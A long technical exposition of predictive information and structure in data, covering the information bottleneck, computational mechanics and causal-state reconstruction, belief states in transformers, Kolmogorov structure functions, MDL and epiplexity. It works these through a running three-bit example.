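Predictive information grows as a power law when no fixed list of parameters is enough to describe the data. Bialek and colleagues work out the case of learning the distribution of a continuous quantity, such as height, knowing only that the distribution is smooth. The predictive information then grows in proportion to √N, because the learner is in effect drawing a histogram with about √N bins. Four times as much data supports twice as many bins, so the model must keep growing, and a predictor with fixed storage falls behind much sooner than in the logarithmic case. Their shorter companion paper, *Complexity Through Nonextensivity*, places English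 text in the power-law class, citing Shannon's experiment in which human readers predicted text, as well as later analyses of large text collections.

### What enters the memory first

In the three-bit world, the present light carries 0.919 bits of information about the next step, the season carries 0.531 and the coin carries none. Raising β from zero shows the order in which the bottleneck starts to retain them.

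The memory stays empty until β exceeds 1/s, where s is the upper limit of the ratio I(T;Y)/I(X;T) over all possible memories. *On Maximal Correlation, Hypercontractivity, and the Data Processing Inequality* (Anantharam, Gohari and colleagues, 2013) corrects an earlier claim that s always equals the square of the maximal correlation, which is the highest correlation between any function of X and any function of Y. The two are equal for a fair bit that flips with probability p. The survey *Communication for Generating Correlation* (2019) gives the maximal correlation in that case as 1 − 2p, so s is 0.98² = 0.9604 for the light and 0.8² = 0.64 for the season. The light enters the memory once β exceeds about 1.04, and the season once β exceeds about 1.56. The coin never enters at any β, because its s is zero.

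In *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck* (2019), Wu, Fischer and colleagues derive a general condition for when the method first learns anything, which gives the same 1.04 for this world. They only conjecture that further variables enter at later thresholds. Here the season's threshold is exact, because the three variables are independent and the objective splits into a separate problem for each.

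| β | Memory names the light correctly | Memory names the season correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.1 | 96% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 99.9% | 50% |
| 2.0 | over 99.9% | 95% |

The memory already holds about 0.99 bits about the light by the time it starts to encode the season. An agent that uses one bit to predict as much as possible therefore remembers the light, which has no effect on its payoff, and chooses the rewarded action half the time. If Y is the next season alone, the memory never encodes the light. The bottleneck doesn't require a hand-written distortion function, but somebody still has to choose the relevant variable, and the whole future is a poor choice for an agent whose payoff depends on only part of it.

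Wu and colleagues tested their thresholds on neural networks. On CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, with 20% of the labels wrong, they predicted that learning would begin at β = 1.0483 and observed it at 1.048. The prediction was less accurate for handwritten zeros and ones with 20% of the labels flipped. The formula for a fair bit gives about 2.8, but the network learned nothing below 3.25. Networks with smaller hidden layers started learning later. Wu and colleagues' explanation is that when a network is too small for a task, the effects of its limited capacity are indistinguishable from noise in the data.

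### Prediction in the retina

If storing and transmitting information takes a lot of an animal's resources, its senses might favor information that helps predict the future. Palmer, Marre and colleagues (2013; journal version 2015) tested this idea on a patch of salamander retina in *Predictive information in a sensory population*. They recorded from 53 ganglion cells, which send the retina's output to the brain, while a dark bar moved across a screen. The bar had inertia but received random kicks, so its path was only partly predictable.

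The team knew the statistics of the bar's motion, so they could compute the bottleneck bound, which is the most information about the future that any code can carry for a given amount of information about the past. The bar's exact position and velocity would provide all that can be known about its future path, but recording them would take infinitely many bits. With a limited number of bits, the amount of information a code carries about the future depends on how it divides them between position and velocity. In one example, 0.42 bits about the past gave 0.40 bits about the future when the code favored position, but only 0.18 when it favored velocity.

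The team needed to show the same future many times after different pasts, so they generated 30 futures and, for each, 100 independent paths that converged on it. They then measured how much information the firing of small groups of cells carried about which future was coming. One group of five cells carried 0.11 bits about the past. The upper bound for a group with that much information about the past is 0.097 bits about the future, and this group reached a fraction of 0.98 ± 0.39 of that bound. Each of the 53 cells belonged to at least one group near the bound, though many groups were not near it.

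The result fits the hypothesis, but the evidence is weaker than the figure of 0.98 suggests. The error bar extends down to about 60% of the bound. Selecting the best groups from many noisy estimates will also make some look better than they are. Palmer and colleagues reply that there is no reason to expect a random group to be efficient, since the brain may read only certain groups. That is reasonable, but confirming it would require knowing which groups the brain reads. The bound also concerns efficiency, so a group can be near it while carrying very little information in total.

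*Learning to read out predictive information in early visual processing* (Sederberg, MacLean and Palmer, 2017) asks how downstream cells could learn to extract the predictions. *Predictive information as an organization principle for both sensory and cortical circuitry* (Wang, Segev and colleagues, 2018) extends the approach to detailed models of the fly's visual system and of mammalian cortex. It computes the most predictive information available for guiding a fly's evasive maneuvers and reports that the principle helps explain features of the circuits. Both are conference abstracts, and the second relies on reconstructed circuits, so neither independently replicates the salamander result.

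Separate evidence indicates that retinas anticipate regular events. *Characterization of Predictive Behavior of a Retina by Mutual Information* describes earlier experiments in which a light flashed periodically and then stopped. Ganglion cells in salamanders and mice responded around the time the next flash was due. This shows that the cells predict, but not that they predict as efficiently as the bottleneck allows.

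### Estimating the joint distribution

The salamander team could compute the bound because they had designed the bar's motion. An agent usually has to estimate the joint distribution of past and future from data, a problem that Tishby and colleagues set aside. With too little data, an agent using the method can mistake accidents for regularities. If each past in the record occurs only once, it appears to determine its future perfectly, even when the data are fair coin flips.

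Longer pasts make this worse. The three-bit world has 8 states per step, so there are about a billion possible pasts of 10 steps. An agent that knew the world was a Markov process would need only the last step. *Circumventing the Curse of Dimensionality in Prediction* (Marzen and Crutchfield, 2014) shows that the resources needed to cluster pasts and futures typically grow exponentially with their length. Using shorter pasts can fail badly when the process has long-range correlations. An agent could therefore need far more computation to design a small memory than to use it. The paper's remedy is to find an exact predictor first and compress that, which helps only if the agent can find one.

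### Deterministic relations and deep networks

When X determines Y exactly, sweeping β never singles out a partly detailed memory. Suppose a memory reveals Y with probability a and otherwise stays blank. Then I(X;T) = I(T;Y) = a·H(Y), the most relevance possible for a memory of that size. The objective equals (1 − β)·a·H(Y), which is smallest at a = 0 when β is below 1 and at a = 1 when β is above 1. At β = 1, all values of a tie. Kolchinsky and colleagues analyzed this problem in 2019.

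Image classification, where the bottleneck attracted the most attention, often comes close to this case because a picture usually determines its label. In 2017 Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby treated the input of a deep neural network as X, the label as Y and each hidden layer as T. They proposed that training has two phases, in which the hidden layers first gain information about the label and then lose information about the input. If that were generally true, it might explain why large networks perform well on new examples instead of memorizing old ones.

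Saxe and colleagues objected that the compression phase depends on the activation function, the rule that turns a unit's input into its output. They found compression with functions that flatten out at large inputs, but not with the widely used ReLU, which passes positive inputs through unchanged. *Neural spikes as rare events* (2023), which discusses the bottleneck in neuroscience, cites this as evidence that the original results were specific to the setup that produced them. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied that their critics had missed the compression because they estimated mutual information poorly.

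The reply raises a real difficulty that affects both sides. In a network without noise, a hidden layer can map two inputs to values that are very close together but still distinct. The mutual information then doesn't fall, but an estimate that sorts the values into bins will fall if both land in the same bin. Goldfeld and colleagues argued in 2019 that the observed compression was geometric, meaning that hidden values clustered together, and Geiger agreed in a later review.

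So the evidence doesn't support the claim that deep networks in general learn by going through a compression phase. But Kawaguchi and colleagues proved a narrower claim in 2023, that limiting the information a hidden layer keeps about the input is one way to control a network's error on new examples. Their theorem doesn't establish whether ordinary training limits that information.

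## Finding the smallest exact predictor and shrinking it

Before an agent can compress an exact predictor, it has to know what an exact predictor contains. Computational mechanics, a theory that grew out of work by James Crutchfield and Karl Young in 1989, answers this by sorting every possible past of a process according to the forecast it supports. Two pasts x and x′ are equivalent if

P(future | x) = P(future | x′)

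for every possible future, however long. A causal state is a complete set of equivalent pasts. In the three-bit world, the coin has no effect on the future, and nor does anything before the present step once the agent knows the present season and light. All pasts that end with the same season and light therefore belong to one causal state, and there are four such states.

Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, use "causal" to mean only that one state follows another with a definite probability. Their theory doesn't cover what would happen if somebody intervened.

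The epsilon-machine consists of the causal states and their transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next observation and next state. The present state and the next observation always determine the next state. Two pasts in the same state give the same probability to every future, so if the same observation follows both, the probabilities of everything after it are also the same. An agent can therefore update its causal state without looking back at the past. It can't do this with a single bit that records whether a lamp has been on more often than off.

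### Accuracy, size and uniqueness

Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that no other way of sorting pasts into memory states predicts better than the causal states. Any memory that an agent computes from the past contains no more information than the past itself, and the causal state gives exactly the same forecast as the full past.

Next, they prove that no smaller memory predicts equally well. Suppose another memory has a state that mixes pasts from two causal states. Its forecast is then a blend of two different forecasts, and the entropy of a blend is higher than the average entropy of its parts. For example, a memory that merges the two seasons leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the next season, compared with 0.469 bits for a memory that separates them. So if another memory predicts equally well, each of its states must contain pasts from only one causal state. Its state then determines the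 causal state, so its entropy must be at least as high as that of the causal states.

The smallest exact predictor is also unique. If another predictor determines the causal states and has the same entropy as they do, it has no entropy left for further distinctions. Its states must be the causal states with different labels, except perhaps for pasts that have zero probability.

These proofs require exact probabilities, discrete observations and time steps, and statistics that don't change over time. They also concern the hardest prediction task, predicting futures of every length. An agent that looks only a few steps ahead can sometimes merge causal states without losing accuracy. *Agentic Information Theory* (Crutchfield and Jurgens, 2025) models an agent as building an epsilon-machine of its environment, but so far the agent only observes and doesn't act.

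### Why exact prediction needs extra memory

The entropy rate is the uncertainty about the next observation that remains when an agent knows the whole past. In the three-bit world it is 1.55 bits.

This literature calls predictive information the excess entropy, E, and in the three-bit world it is 1.45 bits. Crutchfield, Ellison and colleagues (2010), in *Synchronization and Control in Intrinsic and Designed Computation*, also express E as a sum over steps. The term for each step is the observer's uncertainty about the next observation, given only the observations so far, minus the entropy rate. In the three-bit world only the first term is nonzero, because a single observation reveals the season and the light.

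The statistical complexity, C, is the entropy of the causal states. The three-bit world has four equally likely causal states, so C is 2 bits.

An exact predictor of this world therefore stores C = 2 bits, but only E = 1.45 of them contain information about the future. Shalizi and Crutchfield show that E equals C minus the uncertainty about the present causal state that remains after seeing the entire future. The agent needs a full bit for the season because each season supports a different forecast. But the season may change at the next step, so someone who sees only the future cannot be sure what it was. The remaining uncertainty is 0.469 bits for the season and 0.081 bits for the light, which add up to the 0.55-bit difference between C and E.

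This gap can be much larger, so exact prediction can take a lot of memory for almost no benefit. If the season repeated with probability 0.51, an exact predictor would still need a full bit to record it, but that bit would provide only about 0.0003 bits of information about the future. At exactly 0.5, both seasons would lead to the same forecast, so the predictor would need no memory.

The even process, a standard example in this literature, has no such gap. It has two states, A and B. From A, it either emits a 0 and stays there or emits a 1 and moves to B, with equal probability. From B, it always emits a 1 and returns to A. The number of 1s between any two 0s is therefore always even.

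| Process | Causal states | Statistical complexity (bits) | Excess entropy (bits) | Entropy rate (bits per step) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Repeating cycle of four symbols | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Three-bit world | 4 | 2 | 1.45 | 1.55 |
| Even process | 2 | 0.918 | 0.918 | 0.667 |

The cycle and the three-bit world require the same amount of memory, although one is perfectly predictable and the other is very noisy.

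In *Taxonomy of Prediction*, Jurgens and Crutchfield (2025) sharpen these definitions by separating prediction from retrodiction, which means inferring the past from the future. The entropy rate and excess entropy are the same in both directions, but the statistical complexity, which is the memory required, can differ. Marzen and Crutchfield analyze a process with random insertions. Its state probabilities imply that prediction takes 1.52 bits of memory and retrodiction 1.85, although its past and future share only 1.25 bits. Using a machine that both predicts and retrodicts, Jurgens and Crutchfield divide the information in a single prediction into fourteen quantities, which they can calculate exactly for processes with finite models.

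### Estimating causal states from data

An agent that doesn't know the probabilities has to estimate the causal states from a record. *An Algorithm for Pattern Discovery in Time Series* describes a widely used method, causal-state splitting reconstruction (CSSR):

1. Put all histories in one state, as if every observation were an independent draw.
2. Extend each history one symbol further into the past, and count how often each symbol follows the longer history.
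3. Use a statistical test to compare these frequencies with the forecast of the history's current state. If they differ significantly, move the longer history to another state whose forecast matches, or create a new state if there is none.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to a chosen maximum length.
5. Remove states that the process never returns to, and split any remaining state in which the same next symbol leads to different successors.

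The method tests only predictions of the next symbol, but this is enough for predicting any number of steps ahead. If a state correctly predicts the next symbol, and that symbol determines the next state, the agent can predict one step, update its state and repeat.

The paper applies the method to 10,000 simulated symbols from the even process. A 1 followed about 50% of the 0s and 75% of the 1s, so the method gave each symbol its own state. After the pair 01, the next symbol was always 1, which matched neither state, so the method created a third. The forecasts after 0 and after 01 are those of the process's two real states, A and B.

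The user has to choose the maximum history length and the significance level of the test. If the histories are too short, the model misses states and the process looks more random than it is. For example, a model of the even process that uses only the last symbol gives an entropy rate of 0.874 bits instead of 0.667. No fixed length is enough for this process, because an observer who has seen only a run of 1s can't tell whether the run began at an odd or an even position.

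If the histories are too long for the amount of data, chance differences look like structure. *General anesthesia reduces complexity and temporal asymmetry of the informational structures* (2019), which applies CSSR to recordings from fruit flies, notes that in the extreme case the method creates a new state for every history of the maximum length. The paper gives log N / log k as a guide to the longest usable history, for N observations of k possible symbols. With 10,000 observations, this is 13 steps for a binary process but only 4 for the three-bit world, which has eight symbols. Each history of that length would occur only a few times if all were equally common, so shorter ones would be safer.

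*The Computational Structure of Spike Trains* (2010) chooses the length by minimizing the Bayesian Information Criterion, a score that rewards fit to the data and penalizes extra parameters.

The significance level involves a similar compromise. At a level of 0.01, about one in a hundred tests on histories that belong together will split them, so a method that tests thousands of histories will create some false states. *Temporal Memory in Repeating Fast Radio Bursts* (2026), which applies CSSR to the timing of radio flashes from space, notes that a stricter level guards against such splits in small samples but merges more states. The choice of test seems to matter less. The radio-burst study uses a chi-squared test and the original algorithm uses a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, but *An Algorithm for Pattern Discovery in Time Series* reports that the choice makes little practical difference.

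CSSR needs a finite set of symbols. *Inferring Kernel ε-Machines* (Jurgens and Brodu, 2024) instead represents each forecast as a point in a geometric space, where similar forecasts lie close together. The method can therefore handle continuous measurements, and the paper applies it to a pendulum, a simulated butane molecule, monthly sunspot counts and more than a decade of data from a crop field. The estimates converge to the true causal states as the amount of data grows, but the geometry depends on how the user chooses to measure similarity.

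### A simple process with infinitely many causal states

A process can be easy to generate but impossible for a finite agent to predict exactly. Marzen and Crutchfield discuss one called the simple nonunifilar source, which has two hidden states, A and B. From A it always emits a 1, then either stays or moves to B. From B it either emits a 1 and stays or emits a 0 and returns to A. In the simplest version, each option has probability one half.

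After seeing a 0, the observer knows that the process is in A. Suppose n 1s follow. The process may have moved to B at any of those n steps or not at all, which makes n + 1 equally likely hidden paths, and n of them end in B. The probability of being in B is therefore n/(n + 1), and the probability that the next symbol is 0 is half of that. As n grows, this probability rises from 0 to 1/4, 1/3, 3/8 and so on, approaching one half without reaching it. Each value of n gives a different forecast, so there are infinitely many causal states.

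Long runs of 1s are rare, so the statistical complexity is still finite, at about 2.71 bits. But an exact predictor has to count runs of any length, which an agent with a finite number of states can't do. The agent loses very little by stopping at ten. This merges states that the process occupies only 0.6% of the time, and the chance of a 0 in each of them is between 45% and 50%. Marzen and Crutchfield say that even the statistical complexity is infinite for many other processes, perhaps most.

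### Compressing the causal states

When exact prediction requires too much memory, an agent can compress the causal states with the information bottleneck. Marzen and Crutchfield prove that this gives the same result as compressing the full past. A past affects the forecast only through its causal state, so the agent gains nothing by distinguishing between pasts that share a state.

They simplify the future in the same way, by grouping futures that support the same conclusions about the past. These groups are the reverse-time causal states, and they share as much information with the forward causal states as the whole future shares with the whole past. The bottleneck then needs only a table of probabilities with a row for each forward state and a column for each reverse state.

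The even process shows how much this can help. An earlier study compressed pasts of three symbols to predict futures of two, which captured only 27% of the 0.918 bits of predictive information. Capturing 90% would take, for example, pasts and futures of eight symbols each, and accurate probabilities for about 10,000 sequences. The causal-state version captures all 0.918 bits with a two-by-two table.

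The even process's forward state determines its reverse state, so the bottleneck never singles out a partial memory. With the shorter histories, the process also falsely appeared to have several useful intermediate levels of detail.

Marzen and Crutchfield also analyze a chaotic system, the tent map, at a setting where it has four causal states, A to D. As β rises, the bottleneck first separates out A, then B, and finally distinguishes C from D. Ranking the states by how well each predicts the next symbol would put C ahead of B, so the states that matter most for predicting the whole future aren't always the best at predicting the next symbol.

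The method helps less when the recent past contains nearly everything relevant. In the three-bit world, the table shrinks only from eight rows and columns to four. For the simple nonunifilar source, single-symbol pasts and futures give nearly the same results as causal states when memory is small, and do worse only when forecasts must be very accurate.

All of these examples start from known epsilon-machines, so they don't show how well the method works when an agent has to estimate the machine from limited data. Marzen and Crutchfield think that inferring the machine is very likely NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm is fast on all large cases. The time needed to calculate the table typically grows exponentially with the number of causal states. The equivalence also requires a distortion measure that depends only on the forecasts.

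### Belief states in trained networks

If prediction requires this kind of memory, a network that learns to predict sequences might develop it on its own. Shai, Marzen and colleagues tested this in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), using transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. They trained the networks to predict the next token, or symbol, in sequences generated by small processes with known hidden states.

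A belief state is the probability that an ideal observer assigns to each hidden state. If η is the present belief, written as a row of probabilities, and T^(x) is the table of probabilities for emitting x and moving between hidden states, then the belief after observing x is

η′ = ηT^(x) / (ηT^(x)1),

where 1 is a column of ones, so that the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. In the simple nonunifilar source, this rule gives the n/(n + 1) derived above. Unless the description of the hidden states contains redundancy, belief states correspond one-to-one with causal states, as *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) explains.

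The first process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens. Each belief is a point in a triangle, and together the points form a fractal. Shai and colleagues recorded the network's residual stream, a list of 64 numbers that each layer reads and adds to, and used linear regression to estimate the ideal observer's belief from it. The estimates from the final layer closely reproduced the fractal.

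A regression on 64 numbers might find such a pattern by accident, so the team ran several controls. The fractal emerged gradually during training. It also appeared when they fitted the regression to 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the estimates collapsed to the center of the triangle.

The second process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next token but different ones for later tokens. The network kept these states distinct, although it didn't need to for predicting the next token. Distances between its representations matched distances between the true beliefs with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect fit), compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token forecasts. The team found this geometry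 only when they combined all the layers. The final layer didn't contain it, which makes sense because the network can discard the extra distinctions just before it predicts the next token.

This is good evidence that a linear formula can recover the beliefs from the networks' activations. The regression alone doesn't establish that the networks use those beliefs to make their forecasts. The Mess3 network also had 64 numbers available for a belief that takes only two, so the experiment doesn't show which distinctions a network would drop if it were too small to keep them all.

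Later work covers more kinds of processes. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) includes processes whose hidden states follow the mathematics of quantum theory or a generalization of it. It compares the similarities between pairs of belief states with the similarities between the networks' representations of them, and finds R² values between 0.99 and 1.00. *Beliefs in feedback* studies transformers that model interacting agents, where the belief depends on past actions as well as past observations.

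## Telling structure from noise in a single record of data

The methods described so far need either known probabilities or enough data from a steady process to estimate them. Algorithmic statistics, which began with a proposal by Andrei Kolmogorov in 1974, needs neither. It divides the information in a single finite record into regularities, which belong in a model, and noise.

Suppose an agent in the three-bit world watches 1,000 season transitions and writes 1 for each change and 0 for each repeat. In the resulting string, 100 of the 1,000 bits are 1s. How much of this string is worth putting in a model?

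### Kolmogorov complexity and the two-part code

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and stops. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. There are fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand n-bit strings can be shortened by more than 10 bits.

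K(x) depends on the programming language. But a translator from one language to another has a fixed length, so changing the language alters K(x) by at most a constant that is the same for every string.

Kolmogorov complexity alone doesn't separate structure from noise. A random string has the highest complexity, although it contains nothing to learn. Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, illustrate the separation with a record of planetary positions. A short description of the record has one part for the law of gravity and another for the values that the law leaves open.

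In general, the model is a finite set S that contains x. The first part of the code is a program that lists S, which takes K(S) bits. The second part is the position of x in that list, which takes log₂|S| bits. Together they form a program for x, so their total length is at least K(x), up to a constant.

For the season record, a natural model is the set of all 1,000-bit strings with exactly 100 ones. The number of ones can be anything from 0 to 1,000, so stating it takes about 10 bits. There are about 6.4 × 10¹³⁹ ways to arrange 100 ones among 1,000 places, so stating the arrangement takes 464 bits. The total is 474 bits, compared with 1,000 for writing the record out literally. (This leaves out the short program that lists the set and the statement that the record has 1,000 entries.)

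### Kolmogorov's structure function

A more detailed model leaves fewer possibilities to choose from. Kolmogorov's structure function gives the smallest log-size of a set containing x, among the sets that a program of at most α bits can list:

h_x(α) = min { log₂|S| : x ∈ S and K(S) ≤ α }.

Here α is the storage available for the model. The table shows the curve for the season record, assuming the changes follow no further pattern.

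| Model | Bits for the model | Bits for the position | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any record of 1,000 transitions | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| At most 125 changes (one of eight possible limits) | 3 | 539 | 542 |
| Exactly 100 changes | 10 | 464 | 474 |
| Exactly 100 changes, plus the first 200 bits of the position | 210 | 264 | 474 |
| This record alone | 474 | 0 | 474 |

The curve falls steeply at first because each bit added to the model shortens the second part by many bits. After 10 bits, each added bit shortens it by only one. The curve has then reached the sufficiency line, K(x) − α, and cannot go below it by more than a constant. The smallest model on this line is the minimal sufficient statistic. It is the smallest model that contains all the regularities in the record, which here take 10 bits. The other 464 bits are noise, and a larger model would store some of that noise too.

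A model fits well if the record x is a typical member of the set S. Vereshchagin and Vitányi measure the lack of fit by the randomness deficiency, log₂|S| − K(x|S), where K(x|S) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given S. Most records with at most 125 changes have close to 125, so a record with 100 is atypical. Someone who knows the set can describe that record in 471 bits, using 7 for the number of changes and 464 for their arrangement, while log₂|S| is 539. The deficiency is therefore about 68 bits.

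The model's total, 542 bits, exceeds the best possible total of 474 by the same amount. Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that the two quantities agree for the best models of every size, apart from terms that grow logarithmically with the length of the record. Within a given limit on model size, the model that gives the shortest two-part code therefore also gives close to the best fit. This holds with certainty for each individual record, even if the true source is not among the models. The converse fails, because a set can fit the record well and still be much larger than necessary.

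The theorem is useful because a search through programs can find shorter and shorter two-part codes, while no program can compute the deficiency or even approach it steadily from one side. The search can therefore find a well-fitting model without showing how well it fits.

Apart from logarithmic terms, the structure function h_x(α) is also the lowest total log loss on the record that any predictor describable in α bits can achieve. A predictor given only the total number of changes, 100, can assign a change at the next transition the probability (changes left)/(transitions left). Its total log loss is exactly log₂ of the number of possible arrangements, or 464 bits. However, α doesn't include the working memory that the predictor needs to keep count.

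Vereshchagin and Vitányi also prove that the structure function can take essentially any shape within the obvious limits. For some records, every small model fits badly and a slightly larger one fits perfectly. So an agent that has tried all models up to 500 bits and found no good fit can't conclude that a 510-bit model would also fit badly.

They also apply the idea to lossy compression. To send a picture of rain through a narrow channel, the sender can describe a set of pictures like it and let the receiver draw one at random. If the original is a typical member of the set, the reconstruction will have the same regularities, although every drop may be in the wrong place. A distortion function that compares pixels would give this a large error.

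### Sophistication and effective complexity

Moshe Koppel's sophistication (1988) reduces the division between structure and noise to a single number. Suppose a program p halts on every input and prints x when given the data d, and that p and d together are at most c bits longer than the shortest description of x. The sophistication of x is the length of the shortest such p. If p did not have to halt on every input, it could be a short general-purpose interpreter, with the whole description of x moved into d.

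Sophistication is low both for a million zeros, which have a short description, and for a typical random string, which needs only the model "any string of this length". The season record has a sophistication of about 10 bits, apart from constants. *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (2014) explains that a simpler definition, which requires only that x be typical of the model, gives nearly the same values.

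Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd's effective complexity (1996) uses a probability distribution in place of a set or program. The total description length is the length of the shortest program for the distribution plus the distribution's entropy. Effective complexity is the length of the shortest program for any distribution that makes x typical and keeps this total close to K(x). Switching from sets to distributions makes only a logarithmic difference. More importantly, Gell-Mann and Lloyd let an investigator decide which regularities matter, so two investigators can assign different values to the same record. Both measures apply to a single record, whereas statistical complexity is a property of a process.

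### Objections to measuring structure this way

No program can compute these measures for every string. K(x) is uncomputable because some candidate programs run for a very long time and there is no general way to tell whether they will ever stop. Sophistication is even harder to approximate, because it requires searching over models and, for each model, over ways to specify x.

The additive constants also matter more here than they do for Kolmogorov complexity. A difference of 200 bits hardly matters if K(x) is a million. But in the season example, every model on the sufficiency line, from 10 bits to 474, gives the same total. If another programming language shortens one of the larger models by a few bits, that model can become the best one, and the apparent amount of structure jumps. Bloem, de Rooij and Adriaans raise this kind of objection to sophistication.

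Allowing some slack, c, is meant to prevent such jumps, but the result can then depend on c. *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* (2020) describes a string whose only minimal sufficient statistic is the set containing that string alone. If c is at most a certain number δ, all the information in the string counts as structure. If c is slightly larger, the set of all strings of that length also qualifies, and almost none of the information counts as structure. *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems* (2023) explains that Antunes and Fortnow's coarse sophistication makes the slack a penalty instead of a free choice. This string then gets a value of about δ. However, coarse sophistication still depends on the programming language.

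Highly sophisticated strings exist, but nobody can prove that a particular string is one of them. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, derive this impossibility result from a theorem by Gregory Chaitin. Any consistent formal system has a limit L such that it cannot prove that any specific string x has Kolmogorov complexity K(x) > L, and on typical machines L is at most a few thousand bits. The same limit applies to sophistication because a highly sophisticated string must also have high Kolmogorov complexity.

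*Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth* (Ay, Müller and Szkoła, 2008) links sophistication to running time. As Finzi and colleagues describe the result, the running time of the best program for a highly sophisticated string grows faster than any computable function of the string's sophistication. Sophistication is therefore low for many things that look intricate. Milk forms complicated swirls as it mixes with coffee, but the laws of fluid motion and a random starting state would describe them briefly. An agent that can't simulate the fluid gets no benefit from that short description.

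### Minimum description length

The workable substitute is the minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen developed. The designer chooses a class of models H and a code for them, and then finds

min over H of L(H) − log₂ P(x|H),

where L(H) is the length of the model's code and the second term is the number of bits needed to encode the data with it. Because the designer has chosen the class, both terms can be computable.

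In the season example, MDL selects the model with 100 changes because it takes 474 bits, while the literal record takes 1,000. If there had been 500 changes, the count would take 10 bits and the arrangement 995. The total of 1,005 bits would be longer than the literal record, so MDL would treat the whole record as noise.

The same calculation can test whether the rate of change differs between the two halves of the record. Encoding a separate count of changes for each half takes 18 bits. If each half contains 50 changes, encoding their positions takes 461 bits, so the total rises to 479 and MDL selects a single rate. If the halves contain 80 and 20 changes, the total falls to about 448 and MDL selects two rates.

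Vereshchagin and Vitányi give a further reason to minimize the total length. An agent can run many programs in parallel and keep the shortest two-part code found so far. Whenever it stops, the length of that code is an upper bound on the sum of K(x) and the model's randomness deficiency. An agent that tried to minimize the deficiency directly would have no such guarantee.

MDL avoids the practical objections by searching only for structure that a chosen set of models can describe. The result depends on those models and their codes, but the choice is now explicit. Structure that the models cannot describe is treated as noise. With the season models, for example, the first 1,000 binary digits of pi would count as noise, although a short program prints them. Vereshchagin and Vitányi warn that their theorems do not carry over directly to ordinary statistical models, because the theorems concern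 all computable models of a given size.

### Epiplexity and the observer's computing time

Whether the digits of pi count as noise seems to depend on what the observer can compute. Finzi and colleagues build this dependence into the definition. They consider only programs P that can, within T steps, give the probability of any string of the relevant length and draw random samples. Let P* be the program that minimizes

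|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length and E is the average over the data X. The epiplexity of X is the length of P*, and its time-bounded entropy is the average number of bits needed to encode the data with P*. The first is the structure that an observer with that much computing time can extract, and the second is what still looks random.

Here X is a random variable, usually a whole dataset, so epiplexity is not a property of a single record. This change makes sense because simply adding a time limit to sophistication would leave every string with almost no structure. An interpreter with a timer always stops, so it could serve as the model for every string.

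The clearest result concerns pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random seed into a long string that no polynomial-time test can distinguish from a random one. (A polynomial-time test's running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.) If a generator stretches 256 bits into a million, the output has an entropy of at most 256 bits and a Kolmogorov complexity of at most 256 bits plus a constant. But Finzi and colleagues prove that, for a polynomial-time observer, n output bits have a time-bounded entropy of at least n − 2 − nε and an epiplexity of at most a constant plus nε, where ε is the tiny advantage a test can have over guessing.

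The proof uses a counting argument. Probabilities add up to 1, so a model can give a probability of at least 2^−(n−t) to at most 2^(n−t) strings. A truly random string is one of these with probability at most 2^−t. If the generator's output were one of them noticeably more often, the model would provide a fast test that distinguishes the output from random strings, which the definition of the generator rules out. Therefore, no fast model can compress the output much, and the best one is a short program that treats all strings as equally likely.

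This shows how a definition of structure can treat encrypted or pseudorandom data as noise, provided that secure generators exist, which nobody has proved. We learn much less from the theory about how much structure there can be. Assuming that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, Finzi and colleagues prove that there are random variables whose epiplexity grows at least as fast as a constant times log n, which they concede is a very modest amount. Their proof doesn't construct such a variable.

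### Estimating epiplexity with neural networks

Nobody can search all programs that run in time T, so the team uses neural networks and measures the information they absorb during training. Counting the bits needed to store every weight of a large network would greatly overstate this information, so both estimation methods instead encode the training process that produced the weights.

1. Prequential coding adds up, over the training steps, the difference between the network's loss on each new piece of data and the final network's loss on it. This is roughly the area under the loss curve above its final level. If the loss never falls, or falls quickly and stays flat, the estimate is low. The method needs only an ordinary training run, but it doesn't give a guaranteed upper bound.
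2. Requential coding trains a student network on data generated by a teacher network. The cost of each step is approximately the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the student's predictions from the teacher's. This gives an explicit code for the student with a known running time, but typically takes 2 to 10 times as long.

The prequential estimate is usually several times higher than the requential one. The two correlate well across the datasets tested, so the ranking of datasets is more trustworthy than the absolute numbers. Both estimates depend on the network design and training method, and a better program that the networks cannot find would give a different answer.

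The first experiment uses cellular automata, rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. A fixed rule computes each cell's next value from its present value and those of its two neighbors. The networks had to predict a row of 64 cells 48 steps ahead. They quickly learned rule 15, which produces simple periodic behavior, and both epiplexity and time-bounded entropy were low. They made no progress on rule 30, which is chaotic, so the entropy was at its maximum and there was almost no epiplexity. On rule 54, which produces patterns that move and collide, the loss kept falling slowly and epiplexity was high. All three rules are equally short, so a rule's length doesn't determine how much an observer with limited computation has to learn.

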